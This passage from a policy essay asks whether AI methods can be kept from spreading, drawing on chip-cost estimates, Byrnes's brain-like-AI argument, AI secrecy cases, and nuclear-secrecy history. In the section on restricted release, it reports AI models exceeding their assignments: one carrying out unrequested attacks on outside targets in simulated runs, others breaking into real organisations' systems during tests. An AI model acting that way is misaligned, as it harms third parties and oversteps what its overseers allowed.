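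Even a correct rate for the past might not hold for the next 5,000-fold reduction. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts model, the design that Mistral Large 4 uses. As training budgets grow, the model's advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress depends on which model is the baseline, so a trend that starts in 2012 may be a poor guide to how much cheaper today's methods can become.

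Another problem, raised by Epoch AI, is that most of the measured progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Good data does not fit in a few pages, and someone who has only the method would not have it. The example also understates the difficulty for the owner of the eight chips, because it assumes a single year-long training run that works the first time. Real developers spend heavily on experiments first.

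But cheaper computing would shorten the wait. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the owner spends the same amount on newer chips, and Ho's rate holds, the wait falls from 7.8 years to about 6.3. I would not put much weight on the decimals in any of these figures. They suggest that controlling chips could keep a public method out of most people's hands for some years, but not indefinitely.

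### A method that would never need a cluster

These estimates all concern language models and their relatives. Steven Byrnes, who thinks a home computer might be enough, does not expect the dangerous system to be a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argues that researchers have yet to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that whoever finds it could quickly build superintelligence, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. If he is right, the second premise could become true almost at once, with no gradual fall in costs for regulators to watch.

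Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it all as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The design has to fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with basically one brain design, though none of these had an obvious use on the African savannah where that design evolved.

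The size of the human genome sets an upper limit on the size of that design. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The true figure for the brain must be lower, because the genome also describes the rest of the body. One commenter on the post puts the part that codes for the brain at 1 megabyte. Even 775 megabytes is far too small to specify the brain's trillions of connections one by one, so the genome must supply something more like a training method than a set of finished weights.

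This is good evidence for the first premise, that a very capable learning method can be small. It is weaker evidence that a person could write the method down in a few pages, since 775 megabytes is nearly 8,000 times the hundred kilobytes allowed earlier for a full description. It is no evidence of how much computing the method would need. Byrnes bases his estimate of that on his own view of which calculations the brain performs, a view he does not defend in the post. He guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level from scratch, and that in practice researchers would use something like ten H100s, which are cheap and nearly impossible to track.

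He also says that such a system would need a thousandth of the computing that language models took in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, which ten H100s could do in about two months. Another commenter estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. That is fifteen times as much, but it would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

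Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research to separate it from superintelligence. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he expects imitation to take them little further than what people already know. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look useless for a long time, and by the time it could match people, it would have most of what it needed to overtake them. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence. Knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally.

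Some of the objections are about whether the undiscovered method exists. With so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in profitable fields, but points out that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. A commenter replies that researchers have already tried several alternatives to the transformer, and that these match it but don't clearly beat it, which suggests to the commenter that most of the gains come from scale.

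Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the most detailed objections in the comments. He argues that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to find, since a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet the field took years to develop one. He expects inefficient versions of any new method to come first. In his view, a rich company would run one on a huge cluster, probably combined with a language model, and automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter adds that each small step in evolution has to be useful, so a partial copy of the brain's design should be useful too. Byrnes answers that a partial copy might do nothing that existing AI can't already do, so it might attract no attention until it was almost complete.

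Greenblatt also disputes that the last stage would take little computing. Judging by AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, he thinks that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP by that range gives 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 to 60 years on eight H100s. This result depends on two people's guesses, but it shows that a basement laboratory might reach human level and then lack the chips to go further.

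Greenblatt estimates about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, working ahead of any larger group, will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks. This is much narrower than the event that matters for containment. His objections mostly concern who gets there first and how much warning others have. He does not deny that training might eventually fit on a gaming card. If it does, a law against using the method will face the same difficulty whether or not a large company got there a year earlier.

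Byrnes predicted that language models would never carry out projects such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year without human help. He also predicted that in research they would remain tools, comparable to a search engine or a code editor. Evidence from 2026 makes the second prediction look considerably weaker. Models have produced new results in mathematics, which also counts against the idea that they can't go far beyond existing human knowledge. Scher wrote in 2026 that the leading companies were working to automate their own researchers, that people remained important to the work, and that the balance would probably shift substantially within several years. No one has yet shown the prediction about companies to be wrong.

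All of this makes it more likely that the first superintelligent system will be developed from today's language models and trained on a cluster that a government could find, though it doesn't test what Byrnes says about the cortex or the graphics card. His answer is that even if language models discovered the new method themselves, the world would then have a method that needs very little hardware. In a note added to the post in July 2026, he argues that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and compute. A brain-like system would not share that dependence, so he sees no reason to expect the same slow improvement.

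If Byrnes is right, controlling chips will not work, and a government has little left to control except knowledge of the algorithm. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy about the algorithms and a single group far enough ahead to use its lead for safety testing. He expects this to gain months at best.

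## How long can an AI method be kept secret?

In the known cases, secret methods have lasted anywhere from about four months to sixteen years, and the shortest intervals are the most recent.

A laboratory can lose exclusive use of a method even if nobody obtains its model's weights. Researchers elsewhere may discover the method independently, an employee may take it to a new job, or a thief may copy the documents that describe it. Customers may work out part of it from how the product behaves, or distil their own model from the product's answers without learning the method. American trade-secret law punishes theft and breach of confidence but expressly allows independent discovery.

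How soon a rival finds the method depends partly on how many research groups are looking for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has a 10 percent chance a year of finding it, independently of the others. With ten groups at work, the chance that none has found it after three years is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. With two groups, it is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. A law that drove eight of the ten groups out of the field would therefore delay discovery considerably, even though it could not stop the other two. Real groups are not independent, however, because they read the same papers, and all their chances rise once somebody shows that it can be done.

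### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armies had to distribute keys in vast quantities. Public-key cryptography removes this need by giving the recipient two keys, a published key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it.

James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in January 1970 that secure communication without a shared secret was possible in principle. He writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question came to him in bed one night and the proof took a few minutes. He had changed his mind about what was possible after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a telephone link on which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it.

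A practical version took nearly four more years. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set it out in about a page. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, and publishes their product, N. The sender turns a message M, which is a number smaller than N, into

C = M^N mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. To decrypt it, the receiver finds two numbers P′ and Q′ for which

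PP′ = 1 (mod Q − 1) and QQ′ = 1 (mod P − 1).

Then M has the same remainder as C^P′ when divided by Q, and the same remainder as C^Q′ when divided by P. Those two remainders determine M.

For example, if P = 5 and Q = 3, then N is 15, and the message 7 becomes 7^15 mod 15 = 13. Here P′ = 1 and Q′ = 3. Dividing 13 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 13^3 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The only number below 15 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5 is 7, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows only N has to find P and Q first, which is very hard when they are hundreds of digits long.

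Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ therefore had the method to itself for about three years and four months. It did not officially disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. GCHQ kept its role secret for 24 years, but this did not stop others from using the method.

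GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. After Diffie and Hellman published the problem, outsiders who knew only what to look for solved it within about a year.

Secrecy also limited what GCHQ did with its discovery. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. Ellis says they also did not anticipate another early family of public-key schemes, based on a puzzle called the knapsack problem.

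Other cryptographic secrets have lasted longer. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it scrambles slightly different messages. They kept quiet at the American government's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, sixteen years later. Nobody can use such cases to calculate how long secrets last on average, because a method that no outsider has rediscovered is usually still secret and can't be counted.

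### GPT-2

AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in 1973, and they have mostly published their work. OpenAI made the first well-known exception in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version (1.5 billion parameters), along with the training code and data. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) conceded that some researchers could reproduce the results. The company hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

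Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made his own version of GPT-2 without funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

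In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a model the same size as OpenAI's in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling did much of the work. The group used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided, and adapted public code from a similar model called Grover. They did not know exactly how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and OpenAI did not answer their questions. Their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most of the collections they tried.

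This is a better test of withholding a model than of keeping a method secret. OpenAI had published the main idea, which was to make its earlier model more than ten times larger. Somebody needed most of the six months to decide to build a copy, find the computers and build it. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that others had released larger language models since August. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but there was so little misuse to prevent that nobody can say whether the delay prevented any.

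### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it released in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that OpenAI had taught o1 to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the chain of thought from customers, partly for competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on the chains of thought.

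DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable scores, on 20 January 2025, which was 130 days later. It published the weights and a paper explaining the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward, r. In mathematics, the reward might be 1 for the right final number and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

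A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training shifts the model towards the reasoning that produced the right answers. DeepSeek reported that an early version trained only this way improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on difficult competition problems.

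Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely this matches the method behind o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described similar training for its own model in the same week, which suggests that several groups were already close. DeepSeek had published the formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. o1 added public proof that this kind of reinforcement learning worked at scale, and OpenAI's announcement named the main ingredients.

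The four months count only from the product's release. Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 and later identified it as a forerunner of this work. Counting from that first report, OpenAI kept at least part of the method to itself for about fourteen months. A company that sells a product gives its rivals evidence that it can be built and something to study. If the company used the method only internally, as GCHQ did, it might keep the secret longer, but it would give up the revenue.

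### Copying the answers instead of the method

A rival that distils a model, training its own model on the original's answers, may never learn how the original developer trained it. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. A model with 32 billion parameters did better this way than when DeepSeek applied R1's reinforcement learning method to it directly. For a developer with few chips, copying a good model's answers can therefore work better than knowing its method.

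In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of use by distilling its models. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. Both statements could be partly true, and outsiders lack the records to tell. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not easily have used distillation to get the long chains of thought that R1 learned to write.

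In February 2026 Anthropic made the broader accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those are Anthropic's own counts, and they average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary customer's use. A company can block suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer asks and hide the model's reasoning, but it still has to give paying customers the answers.

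### Employees and thieves

In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on o1 and related models. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. An employer can sue over stolen documents or a specific secret, but it has trouble proving which of a former employee's ideas belong to it. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while paying them. A secret can lose much of its value in that time, because rivals in this field catch up in months.

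The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows what American law can do about theft. For almost a year from May 2022, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files in the indictment, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors said that he avoided detection partly by pasting material into a note-taking program and converting the notes to PDFs. They also said that an intern used his badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting his own company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

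In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervision. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google.

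Ding was sentenced more than four years after the first upload. He had taken knowledge of how to build and run large clusters, which is less portable than a training algorithm because it is of little use without the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how developers could secure algorithmic secrets among the questions that still need research. The threat of prison probably deters some employees, but a sentence of less than a year is a mild penalty for taking a secret that might be worth billions of dollars or might be dangerous.

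### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so researchers can measure how long these models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was about four months. In July, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

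These figures measure what models can do, which is weaker evidence of what their developers know. An open-weight developer may catch up through distillation, more compute or a different method, in which case the leader's method could still be secret. Or the developer may have known the method for months while it waited for chips. If it did use the leader's method, the lag is the longest that method could have stayed secret after the leader's release. The lag doesn't include the time the method was secret before release, which for o1 may have been most of the total.

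The developers who catch up in four months are also mostly well-funded companies with large clusters. Their speed suggests that secrecy alone would not keep one company or country years ahead. It does not show that a small group could catch up as quickly, and a government trying to reduce the number of holders would still have fairly few companies to deal with. If those companies stopped releasing their weights, the public lag would grow even if methods spread as fast as before.

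### Using the interval

Even a few months may be enough time to fix some of the software flaws that a new model can exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, to a limited group of companies and other organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had similar tools. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026.

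OpenAI took about five months to reach a comparable point. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it plans to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

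AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, by tampering with software that others rely on. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The ability is therefore in the model, and the public restriction depends on filters that a thief with the weights could leave out.

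Restricted release can also fail during the developer's own testing. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Restricting who can use a model also doesn't stop another company from training one as good. The approach works only if defenders repair serious flaws before that happens, and software that nobody maintains will stay open to attack however long that takes.

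### When AI systems do the research

So far, rediscovering a method has required expertise that few people have. AI systems that can do research would make this less of an obstacle. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

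The companies reported all of these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. Writing most of the code is also different from having the idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers, which comes close to a direct test of rediscovery. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

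If the systems improve, more groups could find a secret method. In the invented example, with fifty groups, the method would have only a 0.5 percent chance of still being secret after one year. The true effect would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model may all try the same ideas, and each copy still needs chips for its experiments. The leading companies will presumably have the best research systems first, and outsiders will get similar ones some months later. The leaders may make more progress in those months than they used to, so the gap in ability could widen even if the lag in months stayed the same.

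Automation could also make some secrets easier to keep. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees need to know the method, and an AI system does not leave for a competitor. Scher notes that automated researchers are trivially easy to copy and harder to detect than human ones, especially if small models can do the work on consumer hardware. But monitoring an AI system intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring a person that way, so a government might supervise automated research more closely than it could supervise scientists.

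## What did secrecy achieve for nuclear weapons?

Secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium seems to have slowed it more. Physicists began the secrecy themselves, before the American government showed any interest in censoring them.

### Physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that nuclear reactions might release enormous energy if each one set off more than one other. In January 1939 he learned of fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. If fission released more neutrons, uranium might sustain such a chain reaction, so Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 history *Scientists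 with a secret*, which is based on the physicists' papers and interviews with them.

By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined in, and two prominent British physicists promised their support.

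Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money for their research. They also expected that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany anyway. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, gives a simpler explanation. It says Joliot apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined.

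On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn the British government. Szilard's plan had needed every leading laboratory to agree. Weart judges that it nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously".

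The war changed people's minds. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

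Two Berkeley physicists had already published an essential step towards plutonium that same month, because they had not realised their work was related to fission. Plutonium can fuel a bomb, and Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting where that step would lead. In at least this case, McGinnis was right to doubt that even a willing scientist could recognise dangerous results in advance.

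### The graphite measurement

The most famous secret from this period concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him to withhold it.

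In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured absorption in graphite and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, also considers the paper with that figure probably the most important one the physicists withheld.

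More recent work makes the secret look less valuable. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. Graphite is made from coke, which Germany badly needed for steel. American manufacturers had exceptionally pure coke from Pennsylvania, and the US government gave the work its highest wartime priority.

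The Germans would also have learned little new from the withheld figure. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted the same value. Park and colleagues think errors in his experiment led Fermi to that value. Publication might have led the Germans to suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given them better coke. Their imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement.

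Germany's secrecy may have somewhat hurt its own research. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Quist reports that strict compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what his task required, also significantly delayed the American bomb project at least once.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate legal category for nuclear information, called Restricted Data. The Act of 1954, which replaced it, keeps the category with small changes. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they require, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has released from the category. An early draft of the 1946 law would have restricted only technical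 information and left basic science free, but Congress found the two too hard to separate.

Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it or writes it down. Officials call such information "born classified" or "born secret", though the Act uses neither phrase. A Physics World review of the book *Restricted Data* quotes its author, the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes more cautiously that the 1946 law "was open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret.

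The rule also binds people who have never worked for the government. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without official help, has produced Restricted Data. Under the Act she may think about the design, but she may not communicate it to anyone without clearance if she intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that the information will be used that way. Quist points out that she might not be allowed to keep her own notes.

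Information leaves the category when the government declassifies it. Under the 1946 Act, officials could declassify it only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act relaxed this test, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk", and ordered officials to keep reviewing what they could release. Companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The United States began to help other countries build reactors, relying on safeguards to stop them diverting nuclear material to weapons.

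In practice the government mostly asked people to cooperate, and they did. In 1950 *Scientific American* removed several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the late 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, when the commission asked them to. Since 1998 only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has been able to classify privately produced information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

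### The Progressive case

The born-secret rule has faced one serious challenge in court. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, and asked the department to check the technical details. Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out an account of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and by asking questions, partly to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

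The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that a writer could create a secret by putting scattered facts together. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, it added that Morland's original work could be "classified at birth". Hans Bethe, the physicist whose article *Scientific American* had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government, saying he did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the concepts in the manuscript.

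On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He gave the example of French physicists who left a basic feature of chain reactions out of an equation in the late 1930s. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

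When the defence said that other countries would get the bomb eventually, Warren replied that at some moments in history time itself may be very important. He did not claim that an injunction would keep the secret forever. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way, and the constitutional test for doing so is very strict.

The orders against the magazine lasted a little over six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter describing the main ideas. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but another newspaper, the Press Connection in Madison, printed the letter in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's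 *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

The lawsuit may have helped spread the secret. A press report from that week, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, described officials as more eager to find the source of a leak than to prosecute the Madison newspaper. Government weapons experts suspected that information had come from the government's own secret court filings. Even without a leak, anyone who read about the case could tell which article contained something worth hiding, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

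The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) in an entry of little more than one word, so no higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own work as secret from birth. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued a private party for refusing to comply with this rule.

There is also little sign that publication had the effect Warren feared. By his count, five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. India was the next to claim a test, in 1998, and many foreign experts doubt that it fully worked. This doesn't prove that the article was harmless, because a country with a secret weapons programme would not announce that it had learned something from a magazine. But the lack of a general description was probably not what kept most countries from building a hydrogen bomb.

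### Three physicists and the open literature

The government already had evidence of how much a weapons designer could do with public information. A weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and officials wondered which country would be next, or "Nth". The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists with no nuclear weapons experience could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

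David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory asked them to design a weapon that would give a small country significant influence abroad, even if the country could make only a few. The physicists had to avoid classified information, but they could have calculations done on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert's reaction could give anything away. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has posted what the government has released about the project.

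After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design that they believed was credible without a test. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, told them it would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memo arranging a briefing on the results, Fulton (1967) warned his State Department colleagues that the results had serious implications for arms control. The Department of Energy still withholds the design and the list of books and papers the team used. The physicists had received security clearances at the start because, under the Act, any design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it.

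Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research on explosives and reactors.

Frank argued that understanding is much harder to transfer than many people believed after the Second World War, when they thought the secret of the bomb could be passed to another country on a few pieces of paper. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and from colleagues and cannot easily write down.

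The report estimated that producing plutonium would be the largest expense for a country following this design. The plant would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's prices, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The design itself had taken three young physicists on ordinary salaries. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it agrees that design information deserves special protection.

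### The Khan network

Information about how to produce fissile material has done more to spread nuclear weapons than any magazine article. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that served Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges and of the firms that supplied their parts, and later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

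From the 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, offering drawings, finished parts and advice together. Libya bought the most complete package. It received drawings of a warhead and ordered thousands of centrifuges, with many of the parts made at a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of those parts, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing, and Libya was still years away from having the material for a warhead.

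The network's physical goods came from particular factories and travelled on ships, which made them easier for intelligence agencies to find. The weapon designs were harder to contain. Investigators later found electronic copies on computers belonging to members of a Swiss family who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, but nobody could be sure how many other copies existed.

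### Secrecy or uranium?

Secrecy may have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons and kept the number of nuclear powers small. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that the born-secret rule may have helped, at least indirectly.

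The Soviet bomb gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay a rival. Soviet spies inside the wartime American project passed on detailed descriptions of the weapon, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. The historian David Holloway has estimated that this intelligence saved Soviet scientists a year or two. If so, perfect American secrecy would have delayed them by about that long. A year or two mattered in the late 1940s, but it is short compared with the decades most industrial countries have gone without a bomb.

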